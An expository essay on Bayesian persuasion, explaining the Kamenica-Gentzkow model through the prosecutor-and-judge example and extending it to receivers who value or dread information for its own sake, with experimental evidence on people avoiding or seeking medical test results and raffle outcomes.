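# Bayesian Persuasion When the Receiver Cares About Information for Its Own Sake

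## The standard model of persuasion and its view of information

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influencing a person's decision by choosing what information that person will get. The sender, who does the influencing, picks a test, an investigation or a disclosure rule, and does not pay, threaten or lie. The receiver sees the result, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the general model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A large literature has followed, although *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that empirical work outside the laboratory is still sparse.

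In the standard model, the receiver values information, such as a test result, only if it might change what she does. Other models drop this assumption and let hope, dread or curiosity affect her payoff directly. They keep nearly everything else, so this section describes the standard model first.

### States, signals and posteriors

An unknown state of the world, ω, takes one of finitely many values. Sender and receiver start with the same belief about it, the prior μ₀. The receiver will choose an action a, which gives her a payoff u(a, ω) and the sender a payoff v(a, ω). Before either of them knows the state, the sender chooses a signal, which is a rule that gives the probability π(s | ω) of each message s in each state. The receiver knows which signal the sender chose. She sees the message, forms her posterior belief, and takes the action that gives her the highest expected payoff. If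 two actions tie, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she takes the one the sender prefers, which guarantees that a best signal exists.

The sender cannot change or hide the message once it comes out. This ability to bind oneself in advance, called commitment, is a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where it approximately holds. US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused, schools fix their grading policies ahead of time, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as it could in any other communication game, so the model gives an upper bound on what persuasion can achieve even when commitment is weak.

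Bayes' rule requires only that the receiver's posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior. A distribution of posteriors with this property is called Bayes plausible, and the sender can produce any such distribution with some signal. The sender can therefore choose directly among these distributions. The sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on belief μ is written v̂(μ). The best signal is the one whose posteriors give the highest average v̂.

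### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example is a criminal trial. The prosecutor and the judge know that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets utility 1 for a just verdict (convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent) and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and he must report the full outcome.

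Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better, as Liang (2022) shows in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* with an example of ten defendants, three of them guilty, whom the investigation sorts into a "convict" group and an "acquit" group. The prosecutor designs the investigation so that the "convict" group contains all three guilty defendants and some innocent ones.

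| Innocent defendants in the "convict" group | Probability of guilt in that group | Share of all defendants convicted | Share of verdicts that are just |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0% | 70% |

With three innocent defendants in the group, the judge is just willing to convict. Adding a fourth would push the probability of guilt below one half, and she would acquit all ten. The prosecutor's best investigation therefore has two messages, g and i. A guilty defendant always produces g. An innocent one produces g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. The total probability of g is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge's belief in guilt after seeing it is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. After i, which only the innocent produce, her belief is 0. The posteriors average to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as Bayes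 plausibility requires. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

No signal can do better than this. The judge convicts only if her posterior is at least 0.5. If she convicts with probability q, those posteriors contribute at least 0.5q to the average posterior, which is 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6.

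Commitment matters here because the prosecutor would rather report g about every defendant. If he could, g would carry no information, so the judge's belief would stay at 0.3 and she would acquit.

### The concave envelope

A graph solves the same problem and also works in cases where counting defendants would not help. Its horizontal axis shows the judge's belief in guilt, and its vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, v̂, which is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. A signal that leads the judge to one of two beliefs can be represented by a straight line joining the points on the graph at those beliefs. The line's height at the prior is the prosecutor's average payoff from that signal.

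The highest such line above 0.3 runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and the payoff along it is 2μ. Past 0.5 the prosecutor already gets a conviction, so his payoff stays at its maximum of 1. The sloped and flat segments form the concave envelope of v̂, the smallest concave function that lies on or above v̂ everywhere. The envelope's height at the prior, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, is the best payoff any signal can give. The best signal produces the posteriors at the ends of the sloped segment, 0 and 0.5. The probability that this signal sends a given message in a given state is the probability that the message's posterior gives to the state, times the chance of reaching that posterior, divided by the state's prior probability. For an innocent defendant and message g, that is 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7.

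Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope lies strictly above v̂ at the prior, which in the courtroom means at any prior below 0.5. If v̂ is concave, it equals its envelope, so the sender can do no better than stay silent. Revealing everything is optimal when v̂ is convex.

### What the judge gets out of it

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. With it, she acquits 40 percent of defendants, all correctly, and convicts the other 60 percent, half of them correctly, so she is still right 70 percent of the time.

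The judge gains nothing even though she learns for certain that four defendants in ten are innocent, because she would have acquitted them anyway. In the other six cases, her belief makes convicting and acquitting equally good, so she would lose nothing by acquitting there too. No message gives her a strict reason to change the decision she would have made without the investigation. An investigation that uncovered the whole truth would have raised her payoff from 0.7 to 1, but the prosecutor's leaves it at 0.7. Similarly, in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a firm that designs a product trial, the customers who buy are only just willing to, and the firm takes the entire surplus.

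### Why free information never hurts a standard decision maker

The judge also loses nothing from the information, and this result holds generally. If μ is her belief that the defendant is guilty, her expected payoff is 1 − μ from acquitting and μ from convicting. She chooses whichever is higher, so the graph of her best payoff against μ is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. Information spreads her belief around the prior, and the average height of the V at those spread-out beliefs is never below its height at the prior, which is their mean. The two heights are equal if all the beliefs lie on the same arm of the V, as the prosecutor's posteriors of 0 and 0.5 do.

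The same argument works for any number of states and actions. For a fixed action a, expected utility at belief μ is the sum over states of μ(ω)u(a, ω), which is linear in μ. The best payoff is the maximum of these linear functions over all actions, so it is convex in μ. By Jensen's inequality, its average over the posteriors is at least its value at the prior.

This is part of a broader theorem that one signal is more informative than another if and only if every standard decision maker, whatever her prior and whatever she has to decide, does at least as well with the first. "More informative" means that adding noise to the first signal can produce the second. Liang gives an example with two equally likely states and a test that points to the true one with probability 3/4. One run of the test leaves a belief of 3/4 or 1/4. Two independent runs leave a belief of 9/10, 1/2 or 1/10, with probabilities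 5/16, 3/8 and 5/16. Ignoring the second run leaves the same information as a single run, so two runs are more informative, and their posteriors are more spread out. The theorem goes back to *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951). *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that no longer required the experiments to have finitely many outcomes.

A more informative signal lets someone decide at least as well, but not always better. In Liang's example, someone who only has to guess the state is right three times in four after either one run or two. Most pairs of signals can't be ranked, because each is better than the other for some decision.

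A common argument for the theorem, that a message cannot hurt you because you can always ignore it, assumes that ignoring the message leaves you exactly as well off as if you had never received it. Linearity in beliefs guarantees this. If the payoff from a fixed action is linear in belief, its average over the posteriors equals its value at the prior, so information that changes no action is worth zero. That equality can fail if the belief itself brings comfort or distress, because a person who doesn't act on a message still has the belief it gave her.

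In the standard model, full disclosure is optimal for an adviser who shares the receiver's aims, because the adviser's v̂ is then the receiver's own best payoff, which is convex. A court clerk who wanted only just verdicts would choose the investigation that uncovers everything, raising the judge's payoff to 1. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, ask whether this result still holds when the receiver's state of mind matters to her directly.

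### When knowing matters in itself

Suppose a woman can take a free test for an illness that would strike years from now, and her chance of having it is 0.2. If nothing can slow the illness and none of her plans depend on the result, the test has no value to her in the standard model because she can't use the result, so she is indifferent to taking it. But she may have a strong preference about whether to know.

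Now suppose a treatment exists. In this invented example, the illness lowers her well-being by 10 units if untreated and by 6 if treated, and the treatment's side effects lower it by 2 whether or not she is ill. Without a test, her best choice is to skip treatment, and her expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she is tested, she takes the treatment only if she is ill, and her expected loss is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The gain of 0.4 is the test's instrumental value, the part of its value that comes from choosing better actions.

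Suppose also that, compared with not knowing, a bad result causes her 5 units of dread and a clear result brings 0.5 units of relief. The expected value of these feelings is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.6. This is the test's non-instrumental value, the gain or loss from holding a belief, or from having it change, with her actions held fixed. Adding the instrumental value of 0.4 makes the test worth −0.2 to her, so she is right to decline it. If a better treatment reduced the loss from the illness to 3, the instrumental value would rise to 1 and she would take the test, even though she would still dread it.

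Instrumental value is never negative, because the receiver can always stick with her old action. Non-instrumental value is zero for a standard decision maker and can be positive or negative for anyone else. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark at the end of their paper that systematic harm to receivers from persuasion would suggest limited rationality. But the woman in the example updates perfectly and chooses sensibly, and a free test would still leave her worse off.

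Her doctor cannot get around the problem by calling only with good news. Lipnowski and Mathevet point out that under such a scheme, the receiver infers the bad news from silence. Her posteriors must still average to 0.2. Lipnowski and Mathevet also prove that the concave envelope still gives the sender's best achievable payoff when that payoff includes the receiver's feelings, because the method requires only that the payoff be a function of her posterior.

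The best signal depends on whose welfare the sender pursues, whether the receiver's feelings about her beliefs affect her choice of action, and whether she can refuse to listen. A devoted doctor counts the patient's dread as a harm, while a company selling the treatment cares about it only if it affects sales. If the dread is equally bad with or without treatment, it doesn't change the patient's best action at any belief, so a company that could make her listen would pick the same signal as for a patient with no feelings about the news. The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, so if she disliked information even slightly, and the rules let her, she would turn it down.

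## Writing down a preference for information

The medical-test example put numbers on two feelings, dread after a bad result and relief after a clear one. Those two numbers are enough for a test that shows for certain whether the patient is ill. But some tests would leave the patient believing the risk is 5 percent, or 60 percent, and a doctor comparing tests also needs to know how the patient would feel with those beliefs.

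Lipnowski and Mathevet handle this by making the belief part of the outcome. The receiver's payoff is u(a, ν), where a is her action and ν is the posterior she holds when she takes it. With two states, ν is a single number, here the probability of illness. The patient's payoffs become

u(no treatment, ν) = −10ν + p(ν)

u(treatment, ν) = −2 − 6ν + p(ν)

where p(ν) is her feeling about holding belief ν. The example fixed p at three points: p(0) = 0.5, p(0.2) = 0 and p(1) = −5. Without p, each payoff is a straight line in ν, as in the standard model. A preference for or against information as such comes from bends in those lines.

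The true state does not appear in u(a, ν), although the patient surely cares whether she is ill. If her full payoff is ũ(a, ω, ν), then u(a, ν) is the average of ũ over the states, weighted by their probabilities under ν. This average is enough to determine her choice because ν is all she knows when she acts. It can also include feelings that arise only after she learns the state. Suppose she will eventually learn whether she is ill, and will then suffer in proportion to the probability she had given to the wrong answer. Her suffering will be c(1 − ν) if she is ill and cν if she is healthy, so its expected value is ν·c(1 − ν) + (1 − ν)·cν = 2cν(1 − ν). This depends only on her belief, and is largest at ν = 0.5 and zero when she is certain.

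### Where the idea came from

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for a person who distinguishes between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves, even if the prizes and odds are the same. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, illustrate what this added with a worker who may be promoted in several years. If she can borrow, she has a practical reason to want the decision early, since good news would let her spend more today. If she has no savings and cannot borrow, early news doesn't change what she can do, so a standard decision maker would not care when it came, but Kreps and Porteus allow her to care. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) call this a "pure psychic preference" and distinguish it from the planning value of early news about income.

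In the simplest version, news can arrive at only one date. Let e(ν) be the utility the receiver expects later when her belief is ν. She values holding that belief at φ(e(ν)), and averages this value over the beliefs she might end up with. If φ is convex, she wants to hear early, and if φ is concave, she would rather wait. Suppose the promotion is worth 1, its chance is one half, and φ(x) = x². Then hearing now is worth 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.5² = 0.25.

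With several dates, a person can care about when she gets information even if the timing doesn't change her beliefs about the outcome on any date. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, describe a patient who will get the result of a genetic screening on October 15. The screening works only in people with a certain blood enzyme, and she can have the enzyme check on October 8 or on the morning of the 15th. The check by itself gives her no information about her health. Under Kreps and Porteus's preferences, she can care which day she has it. She must be indifferent if her payoff depends only on what she believes about her health each day, a simplification that the persuasion models with u(a, ν) also make.

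Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti let payoffs in games depend on beliefs in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989). Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, also credit Gilboa and Schmeidler (1988) with anticipating some of the themes. They illustrate the idea with a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she disappoints the driver. She has M in her wallet, tips t, and believes the driver expects τ. Her utility is (M − t) − θ·max(τ − t, 0). If θ is above 1, the guilt from tipping one unit less than τ outweighs the unit she saves, so she tips exactly τ. Her best tip therefore depends on what she believes the driver expects, although this belief changes neither her options nor the money at stake. Traditional game theory cannot represent this because it attaches utility to outcomes alone. The persuasion problem needs only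 a simple case of the framework, in which the receiver cares about her own belief about the state.

In Caplin and Leahy's (2001) psychological expected utility theory, a person has preferences over mental states, such as anxiety, that arise from what she consumes today and the uncertain consumption she faces tomorrow. This is a model of anticipatory utility, pleasure or pain felt now because of what one expects later. It is formally close to Kreps and Porteus, but it lets a modeler start from a particular feeling and work out what shape it gives the utility function. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (2004), Caplin and Leahy combined their theory with psychological games to study how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen. They show that one cannot answer this question using the standard kind of utility function, which is inferred from choices alone.

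### The main functional forms

Most applications add the receiver's feeling about a belief to an ordinary payoff, so that u(a, ν) = p(ν) + E_ν[u_c(a, ω)]. Here p(ν) is how good or bad it feels to hold belief ν, and different choices of p represent different psychologies. The function u_c is a standard utility function, and E_ν is the expectation under ν.

| Form | Psychological term p(ν) | Shape | Behavior with the action fixed |
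|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation, concave | φ(e(ν)), φ concave | Concave | Would rather live with a moderate risk than find out |
| Anticipation, convex | φ(e(ν)), φ convex | Convex | Wants to know even when there is nothing to do |
| Taste for certainty | −kν(1 − ν), k > 0 | Convex | Dislikes being in limbo |
| Discomfort at changing one's mind | −ρ × distance between ν and the prior | Concave, with a kink at the prior | Prefers to be left with her existing view |
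| Temptation | −max over b of E_ν[u_t(b, ω)] | Concave | Prefers not to know what she is missing |

Concave anticipation fits people who turn down free information about their health and money. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) lists patients at risk of disease who avoid testing and investors who stop looking when they expect the market to be down. Convex anticipation fits people who follow news they can't use. Gul and colleagues call someone curious if she never gains by switching off the news, and information-seeking if she prefers more information in every period. Both traits require her utility at each moment to be convex in her beliefs, and they differ only in how she adds up that utility over time.

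Ergin and Sarver explain the convex case differently. The worker who cannot borrow might still use early news in ways an economist does not observe, such as choosing furniture to suit her future income or preparing herself mentally. They prove that people with a wide class of preferences for early resolution behave exactly as if they were taking a hidden action of this kind. Apparent curiosity could therefore be ordinary instrumental value. Hidden actions cannot reconcile the standard model with people who refuse information, though, because instrumental value is never negative.

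The taste for certainty is modeled as a penalty proportional to the variance of the belief, ν(1 − ν), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0 at certainty. Its main appeal is convenience, since one parameter measures the strength of the feeling and the algebra stays quadratic. Reversing the sign describes someone who prefers uncertainty. The model describes patients less well, because it implies that a 10 percent risk of illness feels the same as a 90 percent risk.

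The distance form describes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having a belief shift from an established position. Lipnowski and Mathevet also apply it to a politician whose reputation suffers when she changes her mind in public. With a prior of 0.2, a fully revealing test moves the receiver's belief by 0.2 with probability 0.8 and by 0.8 with probability 0.2, so the average penalty is 0.32ρ. The penalty depends only on how far her final belief is from the prior, and it is linear on each side, so further news leaves the average penalty unchanged if it cannot take her belief past the prior. For example, suppose a first message has moved her to 0.5, and a second will take her to 1 with probability 3/8 or back to 0.2 with probability 5/8. The average penalty is 0.3ρ with or without the second message. One doubt about this form is that it gives a patient relieved to learn she is healthy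 the same penalty per unit of movement as one who learns she is ill. A modeler who thinks people mind only unwelcome corrections would need a steeper slope on one side.

Temptation comes from Gul and Pesendorfer (2001). The person has a rational utility u_r and a tempted utility u_t, and resisting temptation is costly:

u(a, ν) = E_ν[u_r(a, ω)] − {max over b of E_ν[u_t(b, ω)] − E_ν[u_t(a, ω)]}

The term in braces is the cost of self-control, which is the temptation utility she gives up by choosing a. Rearranging splits the payoff into an ordinary part, E_ν[u_r + u_t], and the psychological term in the table. That term is concave because it is the negative of a maximum of linear functions.

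Lipnowski and Mathevet's example is a saver tempted by a holiday in Hawaii. His tempted side loses 1 if he stays home and invests while the weather is fine, or if he travels and it rains, and loses nothing otherwise. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4 and investing pays so well that he would invest whatever the forecast. Without a forecast, his tempted side expects to lose 0.6 if he invests and 0.4 if he travels, so his disutility from self-control is the difference, 0.2. With a perfect forecast, the disutility is 1 when the weather is fine and 0 when it rains, so its average triples to 0.6 even though he still invests in both cases.

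An advantage of this form is that the dislike of information comes from temptation, so it can vary by topic. The same saver has no psychological objection to learning the return on his investment, because that news does not change his tempted side's payoffs. Here the saver is tempted by an action, but people can also be tempted by information itself. Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, found that about half of participants were tempted by information they did not want to see.

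Some forms don't split neatly into a feeling and a payoff. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences (2001) describe a person who doubts her own probabilities and guards against worse ones, giving less weight to more implausible alternatives. For a fixed action, her payoff is −k·ln E_ν[exp(−u_c(a, ω)/k)], where a smaller k means more doubt. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, so this payoff is convex in ν and she likes information. With k = 1, a fifty-fifty chance of losing 2 units is as bad to her as a certain loss of 1.43. If she learns the outcome immediately, her average loss is 1, because she no longer has any probabilities to doubt.

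All of these forms assign a value to a single final belief that obeys Bayes' rule. News, suspense and surprise depend on how beliefs change over time, and some people may distort their beliefs at some loss of utility, so the forms must be extended to cover those cases.

### Disliking information and refusing it

A person can dislike information and still want it when they can act on it. For example, a patient who dreads a test would take it if a better treatment existed. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's example, a job candidate about to give a talk wants to hear about typos in his slides only if he has his laptop and can fix them.

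They define two attitudes to capture the difference. A receiver is psychologically information-averse if, for every fixed action, a more informative signal never gives her a higher average payoff. She is behaviorally information-averse if the same is true when she chooses her best action after each message. Information-loving and information-neutral have matching definitions. Write U(ν) for the maximized utility, the highest value of u(a, ν) over all actions. The classification is then:

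| Attitude | Psychological: look at u(a, ·) for each action a | Behavioral: look at U |
|---|---|---|
| Information-loving | Convex | Convex |
| Information-averse | Concave | Concave |
| Information-neutral | Linear | Linear |

One direction follows from Jensen's inequality. Let one signal be more informative than another. Whenever the less informative signal would leave the receiver at some belief t, the more informative one can lead her to several beliefs that average to t. Fix an action a and suppose u(a, ·) is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of u(a, ·) over those beliefs is at most u(a, t). This holds at every t, so it also holds on average over the beliefs the less informative signal can produce. The more informative signal therefore never gives her higher expected utility, and she is psychologically information-averse. If u(a, ·) is convex, the inequality reverses, and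 if it is linear, the two sides are equal. The same argument with U in place of u(a, ·) proves the behavioral column.

To prove the converse, Lipnowski and Mathevet take a function that fails to be convex somewhere and construct two signals that differ only in that region, with the more informative one giving the lower average. Grant, Kajii and Polak, in *Intrinsic Preference for Information* (1998), had already linked a preference for information to convexity in a generalization of Kreps and Porteus's model. However, their agent makes no decision, so the two columns of the table would be the same for her.

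Someone who is psychologically information-loving is always behaviorally information-loving, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Psychological aversion does not always imply behavioral aversion, because a maximum of concave functions can have almost any shape. The implication does hold if u is jointly concave in the action and the belief and the set of actions is convex.

Lipnowski and Mathevet's main example shows how far apart the two attitudes can be. The state ω is 0 or 1, and the receiver guesses it by choosing any number a between 0 and 1. Her payoff is

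u(a, ν) = kν(1 − ν) − E_ν[(ω − a)²]

with k positive, so she enjoys uncertainty but wants an accurate guess. Her expected squared error is ν(1 − a)² + (1 − ν)a², which for any fixed guess is linear in ν. All the curvature therefore comes from kν(1 − ν), whose second derivative is −2k. She is psychologically information-averse.

Now let her choose the guess. The expected squared error also equals ν(1 − ν) + (a − ν)², so her best guess is a = ν, and it leaves an error of ν(1 − ν). Her maximized utility is

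U(ν) = kν(1 − ν) − ν(1 − ν) = (k − 1)ν(1 − ν).

If k is above 1, U is concave and she wants no information. If k is 1, her dislike of information cancels its usefulness and she is indifferent among all signals. If k is between 0 and 1, U is convex and she wants full information, even though she would refuse it if she could not act on it. Take k = 0.5 and a prior of 0.5. With no information her payoff is −0.125. If she learns the state but must keep her guess at 0.5, her payoff falls to −0.25. If she can change her guess, it rises to 0. Learning the state lowers her payoff by 0.125 because it removes her uncertainty, but being able to correct her guess raises it by 0.25.

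Her preference for more information, however little, depends on being able to adjust her guess by tiny amounts. If she must instead guess exactly 0 or 1, still with k = 0.5, and her prior is 0.1, then with no information she guesses 0 and gets 0.045 − 0.1 = −0.055. A weak test that moves her belief to 0 or 0.2 with equal probability never changes her guess, and her average payoff drops to −0.06. Full revelation gives her 0. She therefore prefers full revelation to no information, but no information to the weak test. This makes her neither behaviorally information-loving nor behaviorally information-averse, so knowing that she dislikes information as such is not enough to choose a signal for her.

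### Slope and curvature

The classification depends only on curvature, which is easy to confuse with slope. Suppose three patients each have a 0.2 chance of an untreatable illness. Each feels fine, at 0, if she knows she is healthy, and feels −10 if she knows she is ill. The patients differ only in how they feel when they are uncertain.

| Feeling at belief ν | Now, at ν = 0.2 | Average after a test that reveals everything | Value of the test |
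|---|---|---|---|
| −10ν² | −0.4 | −2 | −1.6 |
| −10ν | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −10(2ν − ν²) | −3.6 | −2 | +1.6 |

The second patient's anticipatory utility is linear in her belief, so her dread gives her no reason to avoid the test. Because posteriors average to the prior, every signal leaves her average worry at 10 × 0.2 = 2. A linear term that is the same for all actions therefore has no effect on the choice of signal. If the slope depends on the action, for example because treatment reduces the dread, the term can change which treatment she wants and so what she would like to know. It then works like any ordinary payoff, and she still has no taste for or against information for its own sake.

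Salonia's example of a charitable donor shows that a payoff can depend on beliefs without making the donor care about information for its own sake. The donor has 10 units of money, gives x, and enjoys a warm glow from the amount she expects to arrive. Her payoff is ln(10 − x) + ex, where e is the share of the gift she expects to reach the recipient. For a fixed gift, this is linear in her belief, so she is psychologically neutral. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If she doesn't know which it is, she gives 8 and gets a payoff of 4.69. If she finds out first, she gives 5 or 8.75, and her average payoff rises to 4.92. Salonia points out that she will therefore always choose to find out. To model a donor who avoids the information, Salonia has to let her distort what she learns.

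This also limits what anyone can infer from a person's choices. Adding a linear term to p changes the average payoff from every signal by the same amount, so two people who differ only in that term rank all signals identically. Choices among signals can still reveal the curvature of p. The first and third patients in the table, for example, would make opposite choices about the test. Salonia therefore goes too far in writing that a Bayesian's choices among signals cannot reveal preferences over distinct posteriors.

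The other mistake is to confuse a dislike of bad news with a dislike of information. All three patients dread a positive result and would feel equally terrible after one. Yet the first would pay to avoid the test and the third would pay to have it. The first patient barely worries at a 20 percent risk, so the test mostly takes away her peace of mind. The third patient already suffers more than a third as much as she would if she knew she was ill, and the test has a good chance of ending that. To tell the patients apart, one would have to ask how they feel now or offer them the test, since they would all say the same thing about a bad result.

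## Measuring what people want to know

A researcher can test whether a patient dislikes information by offering her some and seeing whether she takes it, but her choice also depends on how useful the information is. Some researchers therefore make the information useless, so that any strict preference must come from how it feels to know. Others look for people who refuse information they could use, since the refusal shows the minimum size of their dislike. If someone turns down a free test that would improve her decisions by 0.4 units of utility, she must dislike the information by at least 0.4.

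### Refusing useful information

Huntington's disease is a degenerative neurological disorder whose symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, with death about 20 years later. The child of a parent with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. A test developed in 1993 shows with certainty who carries it, and the laboratory work costs $200 to $300. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Over ten years, about 7 percent of them took it, including about 5 percent who took it before they had any symptoms.

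The disease has no cure, but the test result can still help people plan. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not, and much more likely to make major changes to their finances. The standard model therefore predicts that people will want the test unless its drawbacks outweigh these benefits. One practical drawback is the price, which counseling can double. Many people pay for the test themselves, probably to keep the result private. Someone who never gets around to booking the test also looks the same in the data as someone who dreads the answer. Oster and colleagues accept that low take-up alone would be weak evidence against the standard model, since people are also slow to fix their retirement savings.

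The beliefs and behavior of untested people are harder to explain with that model. At each visit an investigator examined the participant for signs of the disease, without telling her the conclusion, and she estimated her own chance of carrying the mutation. Among untested people whom the investigators were at least 99 percent sure had the disease, the average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent of them put their chance at zero. Untested people also mostly behaved like people who knew they were not carriers, although a standard decision maker facing even odds should often do something between what known carriers and known non-carriers do. Another possible explanation is that the disease makes people less aware of their own symptoms, which is the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Oster and colleagues thought mental impairment was an unlikely cause, because people with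 only slight physical signs also failed to update their beliefs.

In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) offered 194 students tests for two strains of herpes, the milder HSV-1 and the more feared HSV-2. Every student had to choose whether to be tested, and the design removed most of the practical reasons to refuse. KPBS (2014) reported that the researchers drew blood from everyone and, if a student declined testing, had the blood poured down the sink in front of the student. Students therefore could not avoid the needle by refusing, and refusing a test cost them $10.

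Thirteen students (7 percent) gave up $10 to avoid the HSV-1 test, and 23 (12 percent) gave it up to avoid the HSV-2 test, while 25 percent gave up $10 to get the HSV-2 test. The abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* says three times as many people avoided the HSV-2 test as the HSV-1 test, but that ratio comes from the half of the sample who did this part of the session first. The strains also differed in perceived likelihood as well as severity. On average, participants put their chance of having HSV-1 at 34 percent and their chance of having HSV-2 at 10 percent.

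People who pay to avoid a test don't always want to avoid knowing the result. In a questionnaire, 15 of 25 avoiders said they would like to know whether they had the virus. Of the other ten, nine expected a positive result to cause unnecessary stress, and five worried that other people would find out. Concern about privacy is a practical reason to refuse a test, and a promise of confidentiality removes it only for people who believe the promise.

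### Wanting useless information

Ganguly and Tasoff gave the same students two sealed envelopes, one with a 10 percent chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10 percent chance of containing $100. The students would open both about half an hour later in any case, according to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014). Even so, 43 percent gave up 50 cents to open the $100 envelope immediately, and 17 percent did so for the $10 envelope. Another 25 percent gave up 50 cents to keep the $100 envelope closed until the end, and 36 percent did so for the $10 envelope. The larger prize made students more eager to know, unlike the worse disease, which had led more of them to refuse testing.

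Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, ran a more tightly controlled version with 700 participants, each of whom had a 50 percent chance of winning $10. The experimenter rolled a die in front of the room and covered it with a cup, so the outcome was settled but nobody could see it. A computer could then give each participant a clue, based on the outcome, by drawing a colored ball. Everyone learned the result about 30 minutes later, and no decision in between depended on it. The screen displayed the chance of winning given each color, so participants did not need to apply Bayes' rule.

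When participants chose between full early revelation and no information, 70 percent chose revelation. In a second experiment with 250 participants, 78 percent did. The researchers also asked participants how many cents they would need to be paid to switch to the other option. With the amounts from those who preferred no information counted as negative, the average premium for knowing was 7.6 cents, or 1.5 percent of the raffle's expected value of $5.

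This design removes nearly all the instrumental value of information, but it might not at higher stakes. Early news about income helps people plan, as Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) also note. This benefit is negligible when people learn about $10 half an hour early, but not when they learn about a bonus a year early. People may also enjoy the process of finding out, which would make the price they pay for a clue a poor measure of how it feels to hold the resulting belief. In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, most subjects chose to learn an uncertain value gradually and an uncertain probability all at once, although Kreps and Porteus's model treats the two alike. The paper attributes the difference to "process utility".

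The way a choice is described can even reverse people's preference about when to learn the outcome. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) presented uncertainty either as a lottery resolved in stages or as a signal about an outcome. People preferred later resolution with the lottery and earlier resolution with the signal, and they would pay for their preference in both cases. The signal is the relevant case for persuasion models, where the state is settled before the receiver hears anything. This condition fits a patient's genes better than next month's share prices.

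### Precision about good news or about bad news

A signal can leave some uncertainty and still be precise about one outcome. Suppose a raffle participant can choose between two partial clues. One, which Masatlioglu and colleagues call positively skewed, confirms half of all wins and is otherwise mildly discouraging. The other, which they call negatively skewed, confirms half of all losses and is otherwise mildly encouraging. They offered each signal below to a separate group, who could choose no information instead.

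| Signal | Belief in a win after a good message | After a bad message | Share choosing it over no information | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals everything | 1 | 0 | 70% | 7.6 cents |
| Confirms half of wins | 1 (probability 1/4) | 1/3 (probability 3/4) | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Symmetric, stronger | 0.79 | 0.21 | 81% | 16.3 cents |
| Symmetric, weaker | 0.63 | 0.37 | 75% | 13.8 cents |
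| Confirms half of losses | 2/3 (probability 3/4) | 0 (probability 1/4) | 72% | 11.3 cents |

When another group chose directly between the two skewed clues, 79 percent took the one that confirmed wins. Across such choices in the first two experiments, 67 to 81 percent of participants preferred positive skew.

These results count against two functional forms that modelers use. The two skewed clues produce posteriors with the same variance, 1/12, and the same average distance from the prior, 1/4. A person with the quadratic taste for certainty, −kν(1 − ν), cares only about the variance, and a person with the symmetric distance penalty cares only about the average distance. Both people should therefore be indifferent between the clues, as should people who fit some well-known models of suspense and surprise.

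The quadratic form also fails to fit the size of the premiums. It implies that a signal is worth k times the variance of its posteriors. Full revelation has a variance of 0.25, so a premium of 7.6 cents implies that k is about 30 cents. The weaker symmetric clue has a variance of only 0.017, so its premium of 13.8 cents implies that k is about 820 cents. Different people faced each choice, and the price list stopped at 50 cents, but these features of the design are unlikely to explain a 27-fold gap. People may be willing to pay part of the premium just to see a clue, however little it tells them.

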